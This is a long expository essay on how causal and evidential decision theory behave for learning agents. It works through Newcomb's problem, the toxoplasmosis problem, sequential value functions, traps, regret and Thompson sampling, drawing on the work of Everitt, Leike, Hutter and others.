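# What causal and evidential agents can be guaranteed to learn in traps and Newcomb-like problems

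## Two ways to value an action, and what it means to learn

Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory are two accounts of rational choice. Under both, an agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, but the two theories define expected reward differently. A causal agent values an action by the reward it expects the action to cause, while an evidential agent values it by the reward one should expect on learning that the agent takes it. These values are the same for most everyday choices. They differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause, as when somebody has predicted the action and set the payoffs according to the prediction.

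Philosophers have mostly compared causal and evidential decision theory on single decisions in which the agent already knows all the probabilities. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, instead studies agents that start without knowing how their environment works and learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Asking what a causal or evidential agent can be guaranteed to learn requires some terms from both fields.

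### The agent and its environment

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets up the problem with very few assumptions. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Leike's example is a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every history. An environment gives the probability of each percept after every history and action. Leike lets this probability depend on all earlier actions and percepts, whereas much of the field works with Markov decision processes,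 a simpler case in which it depends only on the latest observation and action.

An agent that acts forever may collect an infinite total, and infinite totals are no use for comparing policies. The usual repair is discounting, which gives the reward at step t a weight γₜ, with weights that add up to a finite sum. Most often the weights shrink geometrically: γ, γ², γ³ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a little over 95 per cent of the remaining weight always lies on the next 29 steps. The value of a policy after a history is its expected discounted reward from there on, divided by the weight that remains:

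V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …], where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. An optimal policy has the highest possible value after every history. An agent that knows its environment can in principle plan, which means computing such a policy. If it does not know the environment, it has to learn.

### Learning from a prior

A Bayesian learner begins with a class of candidate environments and a prior weight for each. It makes predictions using the weighted average of the candidates, called the mixture. After each percept, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

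Suppose a slot machine pays 1 or 0 at each pull, and the agent considers two hypotheses: the machine is "generous" and pays with probability 0.8, or it is "mean" and pays with probability 0.2. If the agent gives them equal weight, the mixture's probability of a payout is 0.5. After the first pull pays, the weight on "generous" becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of another payout rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second pull also pays, the weight on "generous" rises to 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

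The rule only multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0. If the machine pays on every second pull, the agent above will never learn this, however long it plays. The assumption of realizability rules out such cases by requiring that the true environment be among the learner's hypotheses, with a weight above 0. Leike calls this a weak assumption when the class of hypotheses is large enough, such as one containing every environment that a computer program could simulate. But he also points out that the best-known agent with that class, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. For the same reason, they seem to leave out any world that contains a perfect simulation of the agent, which is a problem for studying predictors.

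Regret measures how well a learner does by comparing it with an agent that had nothing to learn. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the expected reward that an agent forfeits by not following the best informed policy. Suppose a machine has two levers, one giving an average reward of 0.8 per pull and the other 0.5. A learner that pulls the worse lever 40 times in 1,000 steps has a regret of 40 × 0.3 = 12. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner has to try the levers to find out which is better. With K levers and T steps, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(KT). But if regret grows more slowly than time, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. A regret of √T, for example, is about 32 after 1,000 steps (0.03 per step) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per step). Leike and colleagues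 count a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees such sublinear regret. Traps threaten any such guarantee because a single action can put the best long-run reward out of reach.

### When an action is also a clue

So far we have treated the agent as separate from its environment. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a chess program, but it fails for an agent that is part of the world, because facts about the world may then influence the agent's choices in ways it never observes.

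Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add such facts to the model as a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its action a and its percept e. For a single decision, the probabilities factor like this:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The middle factor is the new one. It describes how the hidden state sways the agent. Now write R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a when the hidden state is s. The two values are

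evidential value of a = Σₛ P(s | a) · R(s, a)

causal value of a = Σₛ P(s) · R(s, a)

The two agents differ only in the weight they give each hidden state s. The evidential agent uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that it takes action a. The causal agent treats its action as an intervention, set from outside. This deletes the factor P(a | s) from the joint distribution, so the action gives no evidence about s and the weight stays at P(s). If the hidden state has no influence on the action, then P(s | a) = P(s), and both agents value the action equally.

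### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

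Everitt and colleagues analyze the problem with a prior probability of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, so that P(one box | full) and P(both boxes | empty) are both 0.99, Bayes' rule gives P(full | one box) = 0.99 and P(full | both boxes) = 0.01.

| Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
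| Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. The causal agent values two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing at any prior, because the transparent box adds $1,000 whether the other one is full or empty. The evidential agent's margin depends on the predictor's accuracy, but slightly better than chance is enough. With these payoffs, one-boxing stays ahead until the error rate reaches 0.4995. Everitt and colleagues take this as a reason to think that problems with the same structure are fairly common. Employers guess whether employees are honest, and parents guess what their children intend. A predictor with access to an AI's source code could be more accurate than either.

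The case for taking one box is that nearly everyone who did so left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The case for taking both is that the contents do not change while the agent deliberates. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever she saw, she would signal "take both", and an agent that knows this in advance hardly needs the signal. Philosophers remain split. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent one, and the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* gives 39.0 and 31.2 per cent for a 2020 survey.

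### The kitten and the parasite

The evidential agent looks much worse in the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite are more likely to do so.

In Everitt and colleagues' version, half of all people carry the parasite. Carriers pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and the illness −10. Conditioning on petting raises the probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.8, and conditioning on abstaining lowers it to 0.2. The evidential value of petting is therefore 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, against 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for abstaining. So the evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about something it cannot change. The causal values use a probability of 0.5 for both actions, which gives −4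 for petting and −5 for abstaining, so the causal agent pets.

Evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence. If the parasite works by causing a desire to pet, the agent can notice that desire. Once the agent has taken it into account, petting gives no further evidence about the parasite, so the evidential agent pets as well. The reply seems right, but it depends on the agent's self-knowledge. The problem would remain if a parasite influenced the choice without causing a noticeable urge.

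Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its followers win, in the sense of getting the most reward. They conclude that causal agents lose in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents lose in the kitten problem. The result of this test depends on which agents are compared. In the kitten model, abstainers average −2 and petters −7, so comparing those two groups would favour abstaining, just as it favours one-boxing. Comparing a population of evidential agents with a population of causal agents favours petting instead. Half of each population carries the parasite, but the evidential agents never pet and average −5, while the causal agents always pet and average −4. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who errs once in a hundred times, the evidential population still does better, averaging $990,000 against $11,000. The two problems differ because the agent's rule affects the predictor's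 forecast but not whether the agent has the parasite.

A committed two-boxer will not accept even this. They think one-boxers are rich because they were offered a full box. Business-class passengers are likewise richer than economy passengers, but their tickets didn't make them rich. The dispute is then about whether the options an agent receives count for or against the way it chooses, and more arithmetic on the single case won't settle that.

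### What a finished model leaves out

The population comparison also raises the question of where the probabilities in these problems came from. A causal agent that is certain to take both boxes, and knows how good the predictor is, should believe that the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, not 0.5. It takes both boxes either way. Likewise, the 0.8 and 0.2 in the kitten problem describe people in general. That correlation would not appear among evidential agents, because they never pet.

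In the one-shot debate, the agent's model is part of the problem statement. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent already has an accurate model, and they study "problems that arise during planning". A learner has to get its model from its own history, which is harder than it may sound.

The agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike shows that, under realizability, a Bayesian learner comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows. But it need not learn anything about the actions it never takes, and one of those may be better. For an evidential agent, P(s | a) is not even defined if a has probability 0. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to give every action a positive probability, including actions the agent will never choose.

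The causal agent has a different difficulty. Suppose it has played Newcomb's game a thousand times, trying both choices, and has nearly always found the million after taking one box. Either a predictor or a mechanism that fills the box at the moment of choice would explain this. Both hypotheses can give the same probability to every percept after every action, so the evidential values are the same under either. But the causal values differ, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one if there is a predictor and $979,000 less if there is a mechanism. Everitt and colleagues observe that one can always treat the hidden state as ordinary chance in this way, and they leave the modeller to decide what counts as hidden state and what counts as chance. A learner that observes only its own actions and percepts would have to rely on its prior to choose between the hypotheses.

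So it is not obvious that either kind of agent would behave as it does in the textbook cases if it had to learn. When does such an agent come to do as well as the best policy, and what can be guaranteed if one early mistake permanently rules out the best rewards? Does it help an agent to treat its own actions as evidence, or can a false belief about an action stop the agent from ever trying it and so never be corrected? If a predictor reads the agent's whole policy instead of forecasting a single act, what does ordinary trial-and-error learning settle on? What does "the reward the best policy would have earned" mean when the predictor would have filled the boxes differently for a different policy? And if the true environment was never among the agent's hypotheses, can a more cautious kind of agent still have a guarantee?

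## Causal and evidential value over many steps

A learner acts many times, and its past actions may be evidence about the hidden state. The one-shot formulas don't specify how an agent should use that evidence, or whether its planned future actions count as evidence too. Everitt and colleagues address both questions by extending causal and evidential theory to sequences of decisions. In their model, causal theory has one natural extension and evidential theory has two.

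### The model

The hidden state s comes first, and then the agent and the environment take turns. Each action may depend on s and on everything that has happened so far. Each percept may depend on the same things and on the latest action. Write hᵢ for the history before step i. The agent's model, μ, gives a hidden state followed by n steps of history the probability

μ(s) · μ(a₁ | s) · μ(e₁ | s, a₁) · … · μ(aₙ | s, hₙ) · μ(eₙ | s, hₙ, aₙ)

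One can split any probability distribution this way, but Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to follow the direction of causation, which runs from the hidden state to the actions and never back.

The factors μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, such as the belief that carriers of the parasite pet the kitten with probability 0.8. These beliefs never exactly match the policy π that the agent chooses, because π is deterministic here and specifies one action after every history, while μ, as in the one-shot case, must give every action a positive probability.

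The requirement is easy to meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the evidential definitions below for learning agents and imposes a similar condition, called "grain of uncertainty". A class of hypotheses satisfies that condition if it includes a world in which everything happens uniformly at random.

As in the one-shot case, Everitt and colleagues assume that μ is accurate, and they prove nothing about learning.

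They also give the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps instead of discounting, and they require its policy π to be time-consistent. After any history, π must choose the best action given that the agent will keep following π, so the agent cannot count on a later action that it would refuse to take when the time came.

### Three value functions

Let h be the history before the current step, a the action, e the percept that follows and r(e) the reward in that percept. All three value functions have the same recursive form:

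action-evidential value: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [r(e) + V(hae)]

policy-evidential value: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, π from the next step to m) · [r(e) + V(hae)]

causal value: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [r(e) + V(hae)]

The sum runs over all possible percepts. V(hae) is the value of following π after a and e are added to the history, and it is 0 when the lifetime is over. So each value is the expected reward now plus the expected value of what comes after. The three values differ only in the probability used for the next percept.

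The action-evidential agent conditions on the action it is about to take. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its later actions, and computes the probability of e given that it will follow π up to step m. Everitt and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". The causal agent intervenes on its action, written do(a), which again deletes the factor linking the action to the hidden state, here μ(a | s, h).

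Later work on learning has mostly studied the action-evidential version. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define one such learner, Joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but call its decision rule "somewhat short-sighted" because it does not condition on the decisions the agent intends to make later. Meulemans and colleagues leave the policy-evidential version aside as hard to formalize in their setting. One difficulty is that if the agent's lifetime is infinite, the probability that it follows any particular policy forever is typically 0, so conditioning on that policy is undefined.

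### Why causal theory has only one extension

Splitting causal theory in the same way would not change the agent's belief about the next percept. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that intervenes on its next action would have the same belief as one that intervenes on its whole future policy.

Suppose the agent intervenes on every action from now until step m. This deletes all the factors μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) from the current step onward. What remains is μ(s | h), the agent's current belief about the hidden state, multiplied by one factor μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ) for each percept to come. To get the probability of the next percept alone, we sum over all the later ones. The factor for the last percept sums to 1 and drops out, because some percept must occur. The factor before it then drops out for the same reason, and so on back to the present. This leaves

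μ(e | h, do(π)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

where a is the action π names now. An intervention on a alone gives exactly this. The argument fails for the evidential agent because conditioning leaves the factors for future actions in place. The policy has already picked those actions, so there is no sum over them that would come to 1, and they go on to shift the probabilities of hidden states and percepts.

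The proof relies on a graph with no separate variable for the policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds one, a node for the agent's decision rule that influences both the action and the predictor's forecast. Intervening on that node changes the forecast, and an agent that chooses by intervening on it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Intervening on the action does not change the forecast. So the two kinds of causal agent coincide only if the policy affects the environment solely through the actions.

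### Where the agents disagree

We can also write the action-evidential belief as a sum over hidden states, and compare it with the causal one:

action-evidential: μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

causal: μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The second factor is the same in both lines, so the two agents disagree only because one has updated its belief about s on the current action and the other has not. Both agents treat past actions, which are part of h, as evidence. An agent that has petted every kitten it has met should therefore suspect the parasite under either theory.

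By Bayes' rule, μ(s | h, a) equals μ(s | h) multiplied by μ(a | s, h) / μ(a | h). That ratio is 1 if the hidden state has no influence on the action beyond what the history already shows, so the agents agree. This is the tickle defence again, with the noticed urge recorded in the history. The agents also agree once s is certain given the history, since a further action can't change that belief. They can keep disagreeing only if something stays hidden, such as a new forecast in every round.

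The policy-evidential agent can differ from both of them even when there is only one possible hidden state. Suppose it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.5, and the model gives the agent a 0.2 chance of going out if it rains and a 0.8 chance if it doesn't. If the agent's policy is to go out whether or not it rains, it conditions on that policy, and the probability of rain falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. They answer that most such plans are not time-consistent, because the improbable action would usually not be the best one once it did rain. But sometimes it is the best one, and then the agent assigns rain a probability of 0.2, which seems plainly mistaken.

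### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues' sequential toxoplasmosis problem distinguishes the two evidential agents. Half of all agents carry the parasite. An agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any risk of illness. Carriers and healthy agents are equally likely to go, so this choice is not evidence about whether an agent has the parasite. A carrier that stays away falls ill immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that stays away always meets the kitten. As before, carriers pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, petting is worth 1, and illness is worth −10.

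For an agent that has skipped the doctor, seeing a kitten lowers the probability of the parasite from 1/2 to 1/6. The causal agent uses 1/6 for both actions. Petting is worth (1/6) × (−9) + (5/6) × 1 = −2/3 and abstaining is worth (1/6) × (−10) = −5/3, so it would pet the kitten. For the evidential agents, abstaining lowers the probability further to 1/21, for a value of −10/21, while petting raises it to 4/9, for a value of −31/9, so both would abstain.

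Now go back to the first decision. Without the doctor, the chance of immediate illness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29, and pays the 4. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on the fact that it would not pet a kitten. This lowers its probability of immediate illness from 0.4 to 10/31. The value of skipping the doctor becomes (10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.55, and the agent stays at home. Leike and Everitt published the code for these examples, and its output includes the causal values:

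| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, pet | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |
| Skip the doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |

The policy-evidential agent makes the worst choice here. Its plan to refuse any kitten it might encounter does not cure anyone, and a population that follows this plan averages −5 instead of −4.

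The reason the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor is less clear than the story suggests. In the formal model every agent acts twice, so an agent that has fallen ill must still take a second action, which has no effect. The model gives each of the two options for this action a probability of 0.5. The policy specifies one of them, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the branch in which the agent falls ill. If the model gave the specified option a probability close to 1, the value of skipping the doctor would be about −5.1, and the agent would go to the doctor. Its choice changes when that probability passes about 0.62.

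The formula conditions on the agent's actual behaviour matching the policy, so a carrier that never meets a kitten automatically matches a policy of not petting kittens. But the story is about the agent's disposition, meaning what it would do if it met a kitten. If we add that disposition to the model and condition on it, the probability of the parasite falls to 0.2 and the value of skipping the doctor is −2. The intuition behind the example is therefore sound, but the definition captures it only by luck.

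### Signing a contract and looking into the box

Two variations on Newcomb's problem show what agents do when they can foresee their own later choice. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that obliges it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The transparent box adds only $1,000, so an agent that has signed prefers to take just the opaque box under either theory. The predictor knows this and fills the opaque box.

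The evidential agents do not sign, because they would take one box anyway and expect $990,000 without the contract, but only $700,000 with it. The causal agent signs, takes one box and gets $700,000. If it refused, it would take both boxes and expect $501,000, since it gives the opaque box an even chance of being full. A causal agent that knew the predictor's record with two-boxers would expect only $11,000 from refusing and would pay up to $989,000 for the contract. If the prediction comes before the contract, the causal agent declines, because signing cannot affect the prediction.

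In the second variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Everitt and colleagues list six policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
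| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

After looking, an agent knows what the box holds, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and every agent takes both boxes. The policy-evidential agent would prefer to look and then take one box, but this plan is not time-consistent because the agent would take both boxes once it had looked. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look. The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it is indifferent to looking.

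Turning down free information is strange, and many people would count this against evidential theory. But an evidential agent does badly if it has to look. *Characterising Decision Theories* considers a version in which both boxes are transparent from the start. Causal and evidential agents both take two boxes there and expect $11,000. Both would accept a binding commitment to take one box if they see the million, which would raise their expected payoff to $990,010.

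The fourth policy in the table takes one box exactly when the opaque box is empty, so any prediction of its choice that determines the contents will be wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories* avoids this contradiction by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which has a definite answer for every policy. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent that sees a full box takes it alone with probability 0.99. None of the three agents would do so, and someone who repeatedly watched any of them choose after seeing a full box would soon stop believing the model.

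The choices in all five problems are:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with precommitment | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
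| Sequential toxoplasmosis | doctor, wouldn't pet | no doctor, wouldn't pet | doctor, would pet |

Everitt and colleagues apply their judgments about the one-shot problems to the sequential versions and conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer. But their judgment against evidential agents does not fit sequential toxoplasmosis, where the action-evidential agent loses nothing because it sees the doctor and so never meets the kitten it would have refused to pet.

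### Rewards that arrive later

In all five problems, the action that gives evidence about the hidden state is the last one, and its reward comes right after it. The causal definition gives odd results if the reward takes longer. Suppose the agent decides whether to pet the kitten at step 1, and any illness appears only at step 2. When the causal agent calculates the value of step 2, its first action is already part of the history, and past actions count as evidence. So it uses a probability of 0.8 for the parasite after petting and 0.2 after abstaining. Petting is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so the causal agent doesn't pet the kitten, and neither would an evidential agent. For the same reason, the causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the money arrives one step after the choice.

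A causal theorist would not want this, and the equivalence proof above does not rule it out, because the proof concerns only the next percept. The obvious fix is to treat all planned actions together as interventions, so that only percepts change the agent's beliefs during planning. Meulemans and colleagues describe causal theory this way. With this change, petting is worth −4 and abstaining −5, as in the one-shot problem.

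But the repaired agent can abandon its original plan. Suppose a doctor is available between the two steps and charges 6. At the start, the best plan is to pet the kitten and skip the doctor, with an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4. Once the agent has petted the kitten, it treats that action as evidence, which raises the probability of the parasite to 0.8. Skipping the doctor now means an expected loss of 8, so the agent pays the 6. The agent could stay consistent by never treating its own actions as evidence, even past ones. It would then learn nothing about the parasite from years of petting kittens, even though an observer would learn from the same actions.

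Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, uses this change in what an action means to object to causal theory. A causal agent ignores what an action indicates while choosing it, but takes that information into account in later decisions. Ahmed argues that a causal agent is therefore guaranteed to lose in some sequences of choices. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on his earlier book, sets out the principle behind the objection. The simplest argument for two-boxing is that one should not choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. A causal theorist could reply that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. That reply seems fair for an agent that cannot bind its later self, but accepting it means conceding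 that such an agent may predictably lose.

### The same history, a different choice

The earlier contrast between a predictor and a mechanism that fills the box is one case of a general construction, and this is the result that matters most for learning. Take any model μ and replace all its hidden states with a single one, s₀. Give each history the total probability it had before:

μ′(s₀, h) = Σₛ μ(s, h)

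Every history has the same probability under μ′ as under μ, so the probabilities of each action given the history, and of each percept given the history and action, are also the same. The evidential values use only these probabilities, so both evidential agents behave as before. The causal agent's behavior changes because μ′ has only one hidden state. An action therefore gives no evidence about the hidden state, and μ′(e | h, do(a)) equals μ(e | h, a). At every step, the causal agent now has the same beliefs about the next percept as the action-evidential agent, so it makes the same choices.

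In the one-shot kitten problem, the merged model has no parasite that comes before the choice. Illness follows petting with probability 0.8 and abstaining with probability 0.2, as if petting caused illness. A causal agent with this model values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains.

Other models besides these two also fit the observed frequencies. Half of the population pets, and 0.8 of those who do fall ill. The frequencies do not show how many of the other half would have fallen ill if they had petted, which could be none or all of them. The probability of illness under an intervention to pet could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. By the same reasoning, the probability under an intervention to abstain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. A causal agent may be right to pet or right to abstain, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't narrow these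 ranges.

A causal agent therefore needs more than probabilities, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that the agent's model must also include data about the causal structure of the world. *Characterising Decision Theories* explains how one might get the data each kind of agent needs. An evidential agent needs only records of what similar agents chose and what they received. For a causal agent, an outsider would have to assign actions to similar agents at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee.

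A learner might try to run this experiment on itself by choosing some of its actions with a coin flip. If illness were equally common after petting and after abstaining in those cases, most people would conclude that kittens are harmless. But the merging construction also applies to histories with coin flips, and it yields a model in which petting is harmless when chosen by coin flip and dangerous when the agent chooses it. We would normally dismiss this strange hypothesis by assuming that an action has the same effects however it is chosen. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to come from the learner's prior.

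Meulemans and colleagues point out that they can build a conventional agent that behaves identically to their evidential learner by giving it a single environment with the learner's predictions built in. The two agents still have different beliefs, because the conventional agent is certain of its environment and the evidential learner is not. They would therefore explore differently if their exploration depended on their uncertainty.

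A Bayesian causal agent never resolves the ambiguity. Suppose it gives the merged kitten model weight w and the parasite model weight 1 − w. Its value for petting is −4 − 3w and its value for abstaining is −5 + 3w, so it pets only if w is below 1/6. The two models give every history the same probability, so updating never changes w. An agent that starts with w = 0.2 will therefore abstain every time, even after a million kittens.

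## Traps and what any learner can be guaranteed

If kittens are harmless, the causal agent that avoids them for fear of the parasite loses a small pleasure at every encounter. It could still start petting them, and from then on it would do as well as an agent that had always petted them. After other mistakes, an agent can't recover by changing its behavior. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

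### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors. One leads to a room where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other to a room where it is always 0. Which door leads to which room was assigned by a fair coin flip, the doors look alike, and the agent can't go back.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the left door. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if the left room is the good one and pT if the right room is. The average is

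½ · (1 − p)T + ½ · pT = T/2

The p cancels, so every agent has an expected regret of T/2. A smarter agent does no better, because it has to choose before it has any evidence. Even without the coin, every agent has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two arrangements, whatever p is, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in both. Kosoy makes this argument with a pair of environments that differ only in which of two actions is fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

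Whether the agent is causal or evidential also makes no difference. Normally both would value each door at ½. But suppose an evidential agent believes that agents like itself tend to choose well, so that whichever door it takes, it expects to find the good room with probability 0.9. It will be more optimistic than the causal agent, but its regret will still average T/2, because a decision theory can only affect p.

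If there is a way back that takes k steps and gives no reward, an agent in the bad room sees a reward of 0 and goes to the other room. It loses k + 1 steps of reward if it chose wrongly and nothing if it chose rightly, so its expected regret is (k + 1)/2. With k = 9, that is 5, whether the agent runs for a hundred steps or a million. Without the way back, it would be 50 for a hundred steps and 500,000 for a million.

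### What counts as success

Every action in the bad room gives a reward of 0, so an agent stuck there does as well as any agent could from that position. It is therefore optimal by one common standard.

Write V*(h) for the value of the best policy after history h, and Vπ(h) for the value of the learner's own policy π after the same history. A learner is asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − Vπ(h) tends to 0 as time passes, in every environment of the class it considers. The history is random, so this can mean several things:

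| Criterion | What must tend to 0 | Does an agent in the bad room meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | the gap, with probability 1 | yes |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | the average of the gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | yes |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | the expected gap | yes |
| Sublinear regret | the regret up to step T, divided by T | no |

All three kinds of asymptotic optimality compare the learner with the best way to continue from its history so far, whereas regret compares it with the best policy from the beginning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, therefore describe asymptotic optimality as a much weaker result than sublinear regret.

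Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret when there are traps, but sublinear regret doesn't imply every kind of asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues describe a machine with two levers, one paying 1 and the other 0, and a learner that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has made only 20 bad pulls, so its regret is tiny. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its normalized discounted value is at least 0.1 below the optimum at each of those steps, however late they come. The learner is weakly optimal on this machine, but neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

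### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling achieves optimality in mean, even in environments with traps. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, using its current weights as the probabilities. It follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues have it keep each draw for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. They let ε shrink towards 0, so the stretches get longer.

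Their theorem assumes realizability and a countable class of environments, which needn't be Markov decision processes. In every environment of the class, the expected gap between the learner's value and the optimal value then tends to 0.

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner comes to predict the results of the policy it follows. A Thompson sampler's policy is a lottery over the optimal policies of its hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps a substantial weight, the learner continues to draw it, so its optimal policy continues to have a substantial share in the lottery. The learner can't predict the results of the lottery well without also predicting the results of each such policy well. Now let μ be the true environment and ρ the hypothesis just drawn. Late enough in the process, with high probability,

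value in μ of μ's best policy ≈ value in ρ of μ's best policy ≤ value in ρ of ρ's best policy ≈ value in μ of ρ's best policy

The approximations hold because μ and ρ make nearly the same predictions about both policies, and the inequality holds because no policy does better in ρ than ρ's best policy. So the learner's policy is nearly optimal in the true environment, even if ρ is false.

Leike also gives a more intuitive account. Suppose lever A gives an average reward of 0.5 and lever B gives 0.8. If the learner draws a hypothesis on which A gives 0.95, it pulls A, and the lower-than-predicted rewards reduce that hypothesis's weight. If it draws a hypothesis on which B gives 0.2, it also pulls A but learns nothing about B. The learner corrects this second error only because it sometimes draws the true hypothesis, pulls B, and finds that B gives more than 0.2.

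Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because the agent keeps following the hypothesis it drew even when turning back would be better. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, the agent gets a reward of ½ per step at home. There may be a better reward two unrewarded steps away. The hypotheses differ on when the path to it opens, and in fact it never does, but the agent has to check infinitely often. After the first unrewarded step, turning back is best, with a value of 0.45 if γ = 0.9. The agent continues because the hypothesis it drew requires a second step, though the value of continuing is at most 0.405. The chance of such an excursion tends to 0, but the excursions never stop. Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomizing policy could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues cite a later agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

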